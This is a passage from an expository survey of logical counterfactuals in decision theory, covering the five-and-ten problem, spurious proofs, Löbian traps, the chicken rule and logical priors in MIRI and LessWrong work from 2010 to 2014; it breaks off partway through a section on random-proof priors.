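# Using logical probabilities to choose between logical counterfactuals that are all provable

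## Why every consequence of an untaken action can be proved

A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if some settled mathematical fact were otherwise, such as if 91 were prime or if a computer program that returns 5 returned 10 instead. In decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its actions, an agent compares actions by asking what each would lead to. If the agent is a deterministic program, its code already fixes which action it will take, so asking what a different action would lead to means asking what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true.

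Logical probabilities are degrees of belief, or weights, that a reasoner gives to mathematical statements without having worked out all their consequences. Since 2010 researchers, many of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and the discussion forum LessWrong, have tried to use them to separate sensible logical counterfactuals from absurd ones. Formal logic alone does not separate them, because an agent that can prove which action it will take can also prove that any other action would bring any payoff.

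### The five-and-ten problem

The usual example is deliberately trivial. An agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it cares only about the money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, write the situation as two programs. The agent's program, A(), returns 5 or 10. The world's program, U(), contains the agent and returns a payoff:

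- if A() = 10, return 10;
- if A() = 5, return 5.

Nothing here is random, and the agent has the source code of both programs, including its own. People easily see that the agent would get ten dollars if it took the ten-dollar note, whether or not it actually does, and this is the natural counterfactual. The problem is to write an A() that reaches the same conclusion by reasoning about its two actions, and then takes the ten dollars.

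The problem looks easy from outside because one can plug in an agent that returns 5, plug in another that returns 10, and compare. As Demski and Garrabrant point out, whoever does that has already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, which is most of the work. The agent itself has no such hole to fill, because A() and U() take no inputs and each has exactly one output.

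The LessWrong wiki entry *5-and-10* gives an informal version of how the reasoning goes wrong. The agent supposes that it takes the five dollars, and it knows that it always takes the larger sum. Under that supposition, five dollars must be the larger sum, so it should take the five. Most people feel that a step in the middle of this argument is illegitimate, but it is harder to say which step a formal reasoner should reject, because the agent's knowledge of itself is correct.

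### A false antecedent implies everything

The agents in this literature mostly write their proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. PA has a few axioms about zero, successors, addition and multiplication, along with a principle of induction and the rules of classical logic. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Logicians can encode programs and their runs as numbers, so "A() = 5" is shorthand for the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a complete run of this program ending in the output 5. If A() returns 5, the run is finite and can be checked step by step in PA, so PA proves "A() = 5".

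The "if" in such proofs is the material conditional. "X implies Y" means "not X, or Y", so it is false only when X is true and Y is false. Whenever X is false, the conditional is true, regardless of what Y is about. This does no harm in ordinary mathematics, which needs the conditional only to conclude Y from X and "X implies Y".

Now suppose that A() returns 5. The following is a valid proof in PA:

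1. A() = 5, by running the program.
2. A() ≠ 10, because the program has one output and 5 is not 10.
3. A() ≠ 10, or U() = 1,000,000, because adding an alternative to a true statement leaves it true.
4. A() = 10 implies U() = 1,000,000, which is line 3 in other notation.

The proof does not use the source code of U(), and it works equally well with 0 or 10 in place of a million. PA does not contradict itself by proving all of these implications. "A() = 10 implies U() = 0" and "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" together entail that A() is not 10, which line 2 had already established. For the action the agent does take, however, PA proves "A() = 5 implies U() = 5" and, if PA is consistent, does not prove the implication for any other payoff.

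One of the conditionals about the ten-dollar note has a second proof. The first branch of U() returns 10 whenever A() does, and this argument works without knowing what A() returns. The natural counterfactual seems to rest on a proof of that sort. A proof like the four lines above, which is valid but works only because the agent does not take the action, is called a spurious proof. A theorem does not show how it was proved, so an agent that checks only which conditionals PA proves gets the same answer for ten dollars, for nothing and for a million.

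*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, by Soares and Fallenstein, gives a small example in which this leads to a wrong recommendation. The paper's procedure is meant to find the best action open to a given program. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, tries every action for each outcome, and stops at the first action for which PA proves that the action implies the outcome. In the example, the program always returns Low, and the payoffs are 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so "Med implies 3" is a theorem. If the procedure checks Med before High, it therefore selects Med as the best action.

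The procedure in that example examines a program other than itself. LessWrong also describes an agent that reasons about itself. It concludes that it will never take the five dollars, infers that "I take the five" implies any payoff, however high, and therefore takes the five. According to the entry, whether a real algorithm can get into this position depends on what it can deduce about itself, since an agent cannot take the five after soundly proving that it won't. In subtler cases, which involve Löb's theorem, the conclusion of a proof about the agent's action is true because the agent finds the proof.

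### Two uses of probability that fail

If provability is too coarse, a graded measure might do better, and probability is the obvious one to try. The simplest proposal is to ask how probable each conditional is and to believe the most probable. A coherent assignment of probabilities gives every theorem probability 1, never gives a statement less than it gives something that entails it, and adds up over incompatible statements. For any payoff u,

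P(A() = 10 implies U() = u) = P(A() ≠ 10 or U() = u) ≥ P(A() ≠ 10) = 1.

Every conditional about the untaken action therefore gets probability 1, and they all tie. Some doubt about the action helps less than one might hope. Let the agent give probability 0.01 to its taking the ten, and let it be certain that U() pays out whatever it takes. The conditional with the payoff 10 then has probability 1 and the conditional with the payoff of a million has probability 0.99. In general the figure is

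1 − P(A() = 10) × P(U() ≠ u | A() = 10),

so the distance between a sensible conditional and an absurd one can never exceed the probability of the action itself. The less likely the agent is to do something, the more alike all claims about its consequences become.

The second factor in that formula is a conditional probability, and a better proposal is to use conditional probabilities directly, as evidential decision theory does: it values each action by the payoff to expect given that the agent takes it. The definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives it, is a ratio:

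P(U() = u | A() = 10) = P(U() = u and A() = 10) / P(A() = 10).

Once the agent has proved that A() = 5, both the numerator and the denominator are zero, so the ratio is undefined. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) makes this point for deterministic worlds in general. Given a sufficiently accurate description of such a world, every action except the one the agent will take has probability zero, so the rule gives no value for the alternatives it was supposed to assess.

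The common reply that no real agent is ever quite certain of its action does not solve the problem. An agent may know its source code, but its hardware might fail, so P(A() = 10) is tiny but positive and the ratio exists. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost sure to take an inferior action and would take the best one only if a cosmic ray struck its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has probably been damaged and would pay a good deal to have itself reset, so the best action looks expensive and the agent stays with the inferior one. Demski and Garrabrant use a similar case, an agent that always takes the left-hand path because it would have to be insane to take the right. In both cases the arithmetic is correct, but it evaluates the action in the sort of world where the agent would take it, including whatever made it do so. Demski and Garrabrant add that uncertainty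 about the environment doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still apply the spurious argument to that 95% case.

Another approach is to make the agent take every action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it has real experience of each action to learn from. Demski and Garrabrant think this handles many cases, including the two banknotes if the agent faces that choice often enough, but they give a counterexample. A candidate for a job as a security guard is interviewed by someone who can read its source code. Stealing as a rare random deviation may not hurt the candidate's chances, because the interviewer cannot foresee it or does not think a freak event worth punishing. But a candidate that steals as a matter of policy does not get the job. The agent's experience of random thefts therefore misleads it about the consequences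 of deciding to steal.

### Uncertainty about settled facts

Coherence causes much of the problem because it requires a reasoner to be certain of every mathematical truth, including the output of its own program. Nobody meets this requirement. Asked to bet on a digit of pi that nobody has computed, most people would treat the ten possibilities as equally likely. But a coherent assignment must give probability 1 to the digit that the definition of pi entails and 0 to the other nine. Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the standard foundation for personal probability, admitted in 1967 that a bettor who fully obeyed his theory would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

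Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane discuss several strategies for the bettor in Savage's example. One, which goes back to Ian Hacking, is to treat whatever the bettor has not yet ruled out as possible, even if it is in fact impossible. Another is to let the bettor's odds be incoherent and measure how incoherent they are, so that a partial calculation can count as an improvement.

The bettor's condition is called logical uncertainty. Soares and Fallenstein describe a logically uncertain reasoner as one that may know a program's full code and every rule of logic, yet still be unsure what the program will return. This uncertainty may help the agent with the two banknotes. Until it has worked out A(), both actions have positive probability, so the ratio above has a value, which may well be the natural one. But this only works while the agent doesn't know what it will do. "A()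 = 5" can have a fairly short proof, and an agent with quite modest powers may find it before it finishes deciding. Demski and Garrabrant therefore treat perfect logical knowledge as something that reveals the problem rather than causes it. A positive probability also isn't necessarily a reasonable one, as the cosmic ray example showed.

### Conditionals with impossible antecedents

Philosophers call a counterfactual whose antecedent could not have been true a counterpossible, and they were arguing about such conditionals well before anyone wrote the problem as two programs. On the orthodox account of counterfactuals, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in all the worlds closest to the actual one where A holds. This improves on the material conditional. Suppose it snowed last night and John's train was late. The material conditional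 "it did not snow implies that the train was on time" is true merely because it snowed. The counterfactual is true only if the train runs on time in the nearest worlds without snow, where it might still be late.

Lewis's counterfactuals are no improvement over material conditionals when the antecedent is impossible. If no possible world makes A true, then B holds in all the worlds where A is true, because there are none. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles*, a survey of the debate, gives the example that all the zebras in an office without zebras are wearing trousers. It also quotes the reaction that Lewis thought natural: "If that were so, anything you like would be true!" An agent that replaced material conditionals with Lewis's counterfactuals would gain nothing for A() = 10, because a program's output is a mathematical fact, the same in every possible world.

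The opponents of this view, the non-vacuists, hold that some counterpossibles are true and others false. Berto, French and colleagues (2017), in *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, defend this position with a pair of examples due essentially to Daniel Nolan. It seems true that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have cared. The orthodox account makes both statements true because squaring the circle is impossible. To avoid this result, Berto, French and colleagues add impossible worlds to the possible ones. The usual rules determine which compound statements are true at a possible world, whereas for an impossible world the model lists the true sentences directly. For each antecedent A, a separate relation links a world to those where A holds but that are otherwise like it. In the smallest example,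 one possible world is linked to one impossible world where A is true and B is not, which makes "if A, then B would be the case" false.

The best-known critic is Timothy Williamson, who thinks that the intuitions disappear when one thinks them through. In his example, someone is asked what 5 + 7 is and answers "11". "If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have given the right answer" sounds false. But if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and after eleven more such steps 0 would be 1. So if the number of right answers was 0, it was also 1, and the answer was right after all. Non-vacuists reply that arithmetic would have been different if 5 + 7 had been 13, so one cannot assume that the usual steps still hold. Kocurek notes that they then have to explain why the usual steps are allowed when mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime by supposing that there is one and applying standard arithmetic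 to it. Non-vacuists answer that context decides what one holds fixed. Vacuists, who hold that these conditionals are all trivially true, also have to explain how the conditionals manage to convey the steps of a proof, and it is unclear how they can.

The agent's four-line proof has the same structure as Williamson's argument. Each step is sound arithmetic, and a non-vacuist would say that some step can't be used once we suppose that A() = 10, but would still have to identify which one. Adding impossible worlds allows the answer "ten dollars, not a million" but doesn't guarantee it, because in the semantics of Berto and colleagues the relevant world could be one where A() = 10 and U() = 1,000,000. Kocurek lists the lack of an agreed measure of closeness among impossible worlds as a standing challenge to non-vacuism, and finds the arguments between vacuists and non-vacuists inconclusive.

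### Why a deterministic agent needs them anyway

A philosopher can stop there, but Soares and Fallenstein argue that a decision theory for deterministic agents cannot. Their reason comes from a case in which two copies of one program play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each knowing that the other is identical. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Causal decision theory, the standard academic theory, has the agent vary its own action while holding fixed everything that the action does not cause, including the other player's action. If the other player cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the agent defects whatever p is. Both copies therefore defect, and each gets 1.

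The calculation relies on outcomes that cannot occur, since one program would have to return two different values in the same situation. To exclude those outcomes, the agent has to vary the program's output and apply the change in both places where the program runs. Supposing that the program cooperates then gives a value of 2, and supposing that it defects gives 1. But the program has only one output, so one of these suppositions is logically impossible, and if everything followed from it, the comparison would be meaningless.

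How persuasive this is depends on a dispute that Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge. Many decision theorists hold that defecting against one's copy is rational. They can also say that an agent deliberating about its action imagines only that a machine's physical output is different, which is possible because machines malfunction. But Kocurek reports an example from David Vander Laan in which people seem to imagine something else. A student writes a program that searches PA for a contradiction and prints "Contradiction!" if it finds one. The sentence "If this program were to print 'Contradiction!', PA would be consistent" sounds false. A faulty machine could print the word even if PA were consistent, but people who hear the sentence imagine that the program runs correctly and the mathematics is different. An agent whose code runs in two places, or whose code someone else has read, seems to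 need to make that kind of supposition about itself.

Soares and Fallenstein have no account of how to suppose that an agent's program returns something other than what it actually returns. Under that supposition, a program that copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise should change too, but it is unclear what should happen to programs that merely resemble the agent's or predict it imperfectly. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic the supposition breaks and what else breaks with them, and they allow that these questions may have no meaningful answer. One of their own examples counts against that pessimism. If P = NP, meaning roughly that computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, then the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. This claim seems reasonable now and would still seem reasonable after a proof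 that P and NP differ, although "the cryptography would be fine" would then follow just as validly from the same antecedent.

The agent needs to weight statements of the form "A() = 10 implies U() = u" so that the weight is high for u = 10 and low for u = 1,000,000. The weight cannot be the probability that the statement is true, because all of these statements are true. One candidate is the length of the shortest proof, in the hope that a proof that uses the definition of U() is shorter than one that first works through the whole run of A(). Demski and Garrabrant doubt this, because spurious proofs can also be short and hardly lengthen when the world becomes harder to predict. Another candidate is the share of randomly generated proofs that arrive at each payoff. A different approach puts the weight on theories, including theories too weak to refute A() = 10, and looks at what U() returns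 according to them. Supposing that A() = 10 contradicts a theorem of PA but no law of pure logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* describes a similar case, a world without the Axiom of Choice, which may be mathematically impossible but still logically possible. The remaining candidate is the probability that a reasoner gave to the payoff before it found the proof about its own action. This requires an algorithm that assigns probabilities to unproved statements and improves them over time, such as the logical inductor explained in Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, whose probabilities behave like market prices.

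## Proof-search agents and the first weighting of proofs, 2010 to 2012

The earliest weighting of this kind appeared in 2010, in the comments on a blog post that did not itself use probabilities. The post, Vladimir Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), described a program that compares its actions by searching for proofs about them. It built on related ideas of Vladimir Nesov's and on updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose the output of its algorithm rather than a single physical act.

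### An agent that searches for proofs

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a thousand dollars in one box and either a million or nothing in another. The agent can take only the second box, or both. The second box holds the million only if the predictor foresaw that the agent would leave the first one alone. Slepnev writes the world as a program in which the predictor and the agent's hand both depend on A(), where 1 means taking one box and 2 means taking both:

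- box 1 holds 1,000;
- box 2 holds 0 if A() = 2, and otherwise 1,000,000;
- return the content of box 2, plus that of box 1 if A() = 2.

The agent has the source code of both programs and does the following:

1. Go through all formal proofs up to a fixed maximum length.
2. Keep every theorem of the form "A() = a implies U() = u".
3. Find the theorem with the largest u.
4. Return the a in that theorem.

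In Newcomb's problem, the search soon finds "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and "A() = 2 implies U() = 1,000". Both follow from the code of U() alone, whatever A() returns. The agent returns 1 and gets the million.

One of those two theorems has a false antecedent, yet the agent relied on it. This is harmless because the agent acts only on the theorem with the largest payoff, and acting on it makes its antecedent true. If PA proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,000,000" and A() returns 1, then U() returns 1,000,000, provided that PA proves no falsehoods. So the agent is always right about the action it takes. This argument does not apply to the other action. As a commenter on Slepnev's post observed, "the agent would have got 1,000 by taking both boxes" has no clear meaning here except that the search found such a theorem.

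Another commenter worked out why the search doesn't also find absurd theorems about the rejected action. Suppose PA proved two different payoffs for it. U() has only one output, so PA would also prove that the agent does not take the action, and hence that taking it yields any payoff, including one larger than the agent actually gets. The agent would have found that theorem and taken the action, so the action would not have been rejected. A length limit on proofs leaves a small gap in this argument, because the proof of the larger payoff is a few lines longer than the proofs it builds on and may slightly exceed the limit.

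The agent can't use this argument to work out its own choice, because the argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove if it is consistent. The agent also can't run itself inside a proof, as in the four-line proof about the banknotes, because a record of the run would have to list every proof up to the limit and would then exceed the limit. So the agent can't work out its decision before making it, even though it has complete information about itself.

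Slepnev wrote that proof search adds "admittedly, not much" to the obvious method of replacing every call to A() with a constant and seeing which constant gives the highest utility. Proof search does better if the world contains a differently written program that provably returns the same value as A(), since the agent can discover the connection and take it into account. It still requires that the outcome depend only on what the agent returns. If the outcome could also depend on the agent's source code or number of steps, a world could be written to penalize any given agent.

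### A proof that makes itself true

Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that valid proofs could mislead such an agent. The simplest version of the problem is in Demski and Garrabrant, who return to the two banknotes but change the agent's rule. Their agent spends a fixed time looking for proofs of sentences of the form

"A() = 5 implies U() = x, and A() = 10 implies U() = y",

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. This looks safe, since one would not expect a proof that the five-dollar note is worth more.

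The trouble comes from Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if S is provable then S", then PA proves S. The theorem is surprising because "if S is provable then S" sounds like something one should be able to say about any S at all, given that PA is trustworthy. In fact PA can say it only about statements that it proves anyway. Let S be the sentence "A() = 5 implies U() = 5, and A() = 10 implies U() = 0". Then:

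1. Suppose that S is provable.
2. The agent's search then finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. U() pays 5 when A() = 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A() is not 10, so the second half of S is true as well, like any conditional with a false antecedent.
5. So S is true.

These steps use only the source code of A() and U(), and PA can carry them out. PA therefore proves "if S is provable then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

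S is true, and the agent made no logical mistake. "Taking the ten yields nothing" holds only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and the agent doesn't take the ten because it proved that sentence. A longer search won't help. The proof of S in line 2 has to fit within the "fixed time" of the agent's search, so the argument strictly needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Demski and Garrabrant therefore claim that the agent always takes the five if it searches for long enough.

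Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, had published a more contrived example two years after his original post. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (cousin_it, 2012), the agent receives a proof from another program, Q, instead of searching for one itself. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is at least as good as the alternatives, the agent takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. Q goes through all proofs, looking only for a proof of the sentence "action 1 yields 5, and not taking action 1 yields at most 5". If that sentence is provable, Q finds the proof, the agent takes action 1, and the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, so Q gives the agent its proof and the agent gets 5.

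Nesov commented that Q differs from an ordinary proof searcher only in that it ignores the natural proofs. Everything it outputs is correct. An agent therefore cannot safely rely on a source of mathematical arguments just because the arguments are valid.

### Which search rules fall into the trap

Line 2 of the derivation depends on the agent's design, because it requires that a proof of S be enough on its own to make the agent return 5. Demski and Garrabrant's rule meets this requirement because the agent returns 5 if it finds any proof with x greater than y, regardless of what else it finds or in what order. The agent can also find the natural theorem, with x = 5 and y = 10, but the rule does not use it. Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by treating the two actions unequally.

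Slepnev's original rule does not meet the requirement. If S is provable, an agent that collects all the proofs up to its limit has both "the ten yields 0" and "the ten yields 10", and it acts on the larger figure, so line 2 fails. We can also prove directly that this agent takes the ten. Suppose it returned 5 even though the proof of "A() = 10 implies U() = 10" was within its limit. Since it always picks the action with the largest proven payoff, it must have found a theorem that the five yields at least 10. But it took the five and got 5, so that theorem is false, and PA proves no false theorems.

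The January 2012 post *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* applies the same reasoning to an agent that has a time limit for proving lower bounds of the form "A() = a implies U() is at least u". Once the search is long enough to prove that one-boxing yields at least a million, the agent must end up with at least a million. So taking the best result over all proofs up to a length bound protects the agent from the Löbian trap if the bound is large enough to include the natural proof about the best action. With a smaller bound, the agent may well take the five, but only because it found no proof of what the ten was worth.

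An agent that stops at the first usable proof is harder to assess. PA can get from "S is provable" to "the agent returns 5" only by proving that no proof favouring the ten comes earlier, and in general it can't prove that. cousin_it repeatedly raised this objection with gRR, a reader who was trying to design a world that would deceive an agent searching proofs in order of length, and none of gRR's attempts succeeded.

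Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with known search order*, settled the question for agents with a simple search order that they know. For each action, such an agent goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first one that PA proves the action yields. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. Suppose that it tries 0 first for the ten and 5 first for the five. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the ten, then every payoff for the ten would be provable, so the agent would store 0 for it and take the five. PA therefore proves "if it is provable that the agent doesn't take the ten, then it doesn't", and by Löb's theorem PA also proves that the agent doesn't take the ten. The agent then takes the five. If the agent tries 10 first for the ten, the argument fails, because the agent would store 10 and take the ten.

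Benson-Tilsen proves that such an agent's choice depends only on each action's true payoff and the first payoff the agent tries for that action. The only search strategy guaranteed to find the best action, whatever the true payoffs, is to try the highest possible payoff first for every action. If the agent starts lower for some action, there is a possible world where that action is the best and the agent never takes it.

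Searching for short proofs first cannot replace this. With two banknotes, the natural proofs are very short, so the agent would find them in time. But cousin_it adds a long calculation to the branch of U() that pays 10. The natural proof then has to include the calculation, while a spurious proof can be shorter because it can leave out a branch that the agent never enters. If the calculation is in the branch that pays 0 instead, the agent may make the right choice because of a spurious proof, and its behaviour would look normal.

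### Playing chicken with the universe

The best-known remedy is Nesov's. He formulated it in April 2011 as an instruction to perform at once any action that implies an absurdity, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, published it that December with a proof that it works. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. If PA proves "A() ≠ a" for some action a, return a.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves "A() = a implies U() = u".
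3. Return the action with the highest payoff found.

Step 1 is the chicken rule: if PA proves that the agent won't take an action, the agent takes it. The LessWrong agent that took the five because it had proved it never would did this by accident, but here the behaviour is deliberate. If PA proved "A() ≠ 5", the agent would take the five and the theorem would be false. So as long as PA proves only truths, there is no action that PA proves the agent won't take, and step 1 is never triggered.

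This also removes the vacuous conditionals. In Newcomb's problem, PA can prove from the code of U() that one-boxing yields 1,000,000. If PA also proved that one-boxing yields 42, it would prove that the agent does not one-box, which it cannot do. So each action has exactly one provable payoff, the natural one, and the agent one-boxes. The four-line proof that the untaken note is worth a million fails because PA can no longer prove its second line.

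Slepnev first wrote that a proof of "A() ≠ 1" would make the formal system inconsistent. A reader called Misha pointed out that it would only make the system unsound, meaning that the system proves something false. The system might still be consistent, because it might not be able to prove what the agent actually does. It also can't prove that each action has only one provable payoff, since that would require proving its own soundness.

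The full guarantee depends on knowing that no proof exists. A finite search cannot establish this in general, and an unlimited search never ends if there is no proof to find. Slepnev therefore gives the agent a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. A program that searches for a proof of "A() ≠ a" stops if and only if a proof exists, so the oracle can answer the question in step 1.

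A real computer can only search proofs up to some length, so the guarantee is limited too. Suppose the agent looks for payoffs among proofs up to length L. Two conflicting payoffs for the same action would then combine into a proof of "A() ≠ a" that is a little longer than 2L. If the agent applies the chicken rule to all proofs up to that greater length, it will find no conflicting payoffs within L. But L also has to be large enough to include the natural proofs, whose length depends on the world. Slepnev disliked that his 2010 agent relied on such a limit, "a magic constant" that nobody could read off the world program. But if the agent searched without a limit and stopped at the first result, it might stop at a silly one and make it true.

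One reader proposed calling a conditional silly if its antecedent is easier to refute, or its consequent easier to prove, than the conditional is to prove. Slepnev replied that he could set Löbian traps for that definition by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

When an agent uses Soares and Fallenstein's best-outcome-first search to make its own choice, the search acts as a milder version of the chicken rule that lets some spurious conditionals through. It works better here than it did when judging a program that always returned Low. If PA proves that the agent won't take some action, then PA also proves that the action leads to the best outcome. The agent must therefore return either that action, which would contradict the proof that it won't take it, or another action that PA proves leads to the best outcome. In the second case, the proof is correct about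 what the agent gets. So the agent either obtains the best possible outcome or finds no spurious conditionals.

The two banknotes show how the first possibility comes about. If the agent first checks whether taking the ten yields ten dollars, it finds a proof and takes the ten immediately. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves that the agent doesn't take the five, and therefore that if the agent takes the five, it gets ten dollars. That last theorem is spurious, but it doesn't harm the agent, which still takes the ten.

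Few people are satisfied with the chicken rule, however. Benson-Tilsen objects that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that nobody knows whether it would keep the rule if it could edit its own code. Nesov was enthusiastic at first, because the rule gives a consistent theory of what follows from each action, including the ones not taken. He then noticed that replacing the agent with an equivalent program too opaque to analyze in PA would achieve much the same thing. But that requires finding every copy of the agent in the world, and anyone who can do that has already solved the problem.

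The consistent theories are also strange. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent would take both boxes only if the chicken rule had fired, so the theory in which it takes both boxes describes a world where PA has proved a falsehood. An exact copy of the agent still makes the same choice in that world, but a near-copy that checks the actions in a different order might not. This is a problem if the agent is playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against the near-copy.

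### Weighting payoffs by the length of an assumption

All these agents need to prove an exact payoff, or at least a lower bound. If the chicken-rule agent finds no payoff for some action in step 2, Slepnev instructs it to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair". The agent will often fail to find one. Soares and Fallenstein mention worlds with an element of chance, and worlds where other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

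Several readers suggested giving the agent a small chance of acting at random, so that it could calculate with conditional expectations. cousin_it responded by asking how this would work in Newcomb's problem, where the agent's program runs once in the prediction and once in the choice. If both runs share the same random event, the problem statement implicitly specifies where the agent's copies are. If each run has its own random event, a random action in one gives no information about the other, and the agent still faces the original logical question.

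A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post describes a more direct approach. The agent would call a function that gives a probability to any logical statement, look up "A() = a implies U() = u" for every action and payoff, and maximise expected utility. The commenter assumes that the probabilities for different payoffs of one action add up, since the payoffs exclude each other. This works only if the numbers are conditional probabilities of the payoffs given the action. The conditionals themselves don't exclude each other, because they are all true if the agent does something else. With three possible payoffs and a probability of one half for the action, their probabilities sum to 2.

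The same commenter had once hoped to judge such functions by how little probability they assign to false statements, but gives a counterexample. Suppose action 1 yields 1,000 and action 2 yields 5. A malicious function assigns 99% to "action 1 yields 1" and 99% to "action 2 yields 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are then true, and the function scores very well for accuracy even though the agent got 995 less than it could have. Scoring logical probabilities by their truth is therefore not enough to produce sensible counterfactuals.

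Another comment in the thread specifies actual weights. Its author wanted the agent to cope with statements that are too hard to prove, and proposed to let it help itself to assumptions. Instead of "A() = a implies U() = u", the agent proves

"X and A() = a implies U() = u",

where X can be any statement, with no evidence for it required. Such theorems are easy to come by. For each action the agent collects the pairs (X, u) that it has managed to prove and gives each payoff a weight of one divided by the length of X. The score of an action is the sum

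V(a) = Σ u / length(X)

over all the pairs found for a, and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Short assumptions count for more than long ones, much as people prefer a simple hypothesis to a complicated one.

Slepnev saw at once that the flaw was allowing X to be "false". "False and A() = a" implies every payoff for every action, and "false" is about the shortest possible assumption. Written as "0 = 1", it has three symbols and a weight of one third, so a single theorem with a payoff of 3,000,000 adds a million to an action's score. A sensible ten-symbol assumption, under which the ten-dollar note yields 10 and the five-dollar note yields 5, separates their scores by only half a point. The agent therefore takes whichever note happened to collect larger absurd payoffs before time ran out.

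The comment's claim that the calculation is valid for the chosen action "for the same reason as in the post" is wrong. Slepnev's agent makes the antecedent of its theorem true by acting. Here the antecedent has two parts, and the agent's action can make only one of them true. If the other part, X, is false, the action cannot change that.

Long assumptions also outweigh short ones in total, which is the opposite of what the proposal intended. The number of statements of a given length grows exponentially with the length, while the weight of each one shrinks only in inverse proportion to it. Weights that shrank fast enough would fix this, but they would make "false" even more dominant.

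Someone in the thread suggested a relevant or paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. This would handle the case where X is "false", but X could also be "U() = 1,000,000". The standard relevant logics still let you infer U() = 1,000,000 from "U() = 1,000,000 and A() = 5", since the conclusion is part of the premise. This X is convenient to assume and not contradictory on its face, and its length has no bearing on whether it is true.

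A commenter also objected that the agent adds up only the assumptions it has examined and so treats all others as having probability zero. The commenter cited Branden Fitelson's argument that Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories, and concluded that the agent's choice could be arbitrarily far from the best Bayesian one.

The most promising repair takes the assumptions from the world program instead of letting the agent make them up. In the simplest case, the world depends on one unknown fact, and a function fact() returns 1 or 0 for it. The agent proves what each action yields for each value and weights the results by the probability of that value. Suppose the ten-dollar note is genuine if fact() = 1 and worthless otherwise, and the agent gives the first case a probability of 0.7. The ten is then worth 7 and the five is worth 5. "False" can't be one of the assumptions,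 because fact() can't return it, and the weights add up to one.

The commenter who proposed this left open where the 0.7 should come from, mentioning a prior distribution or some way to "magically infer" it. If the agent can read the code of fact(), it could also compute the answer. If it does and gets 0, then "fact() = 1 and A() = 10" implies any payoff, and the spurious conditionals return, this time because of the fact rather than the action.

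## Random proofs as a source of probabilities, 2013 to 2014

The 2010 thread left open where an agent's probabilities for mathematical facts should come from. Slepnev brought a version of that question to a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in September 2013. He and Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, contributed most of the ideas that followed, which built on earlier ideas from Wei Dai. Slepnev's account, *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, appeared on LessWrong the same month. It describes two attempts that failed and one that he thought worked.

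The workshop's problem was a wager on a digit of pi. If the digit comes out one way, a predictor asks the agent for money. If it had come out the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent a larger sum, but only if it foresaw that the agent would pay when asked. An agent too weak to compute the digit treats it like a coin toss and agrees to pay. It would also want any cleverer agent it builds to pay, even though that agent would find the digit as obvious as 1 = 1. To do so, the cleverer agent would have to keep using its maker's probabilities. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an earlier LessWrong post, had already raised the question of how to formalize such a "logical prior". Slepnev guessed that it would be a probability distribution over theories, including inconsistent ones that the maker did not know to be inconsistent.

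An agent that compares its own actions needs something similar. If A() returns 5, then PA plus "A() = 10" is inconsistent. The agent wants to know what U() returns according to that theory, before the contradiction is used to prove everything.

### Two attempts that failed

Christiano and Benja Fallenstein already had a way to spread probability over all consistent theories. They start with a theory that has no axioms and go through every sentence in turn. If the theory so far proves the sentence or its negation, they leave the theory unchanged. Otherwise they choose at random which of the two to add as an axiom. Every consistent theory with finitely many axioms gets a positive probability, and Slepnev thought that a variant could handle theories like PA, which has infinitely many. The method also gives sensible conditional probabilities, such as the probability that PA is consistent, given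 PA. But it gives zero probability to a false digit of pi once PA is in the theory, because PA proves the true one.

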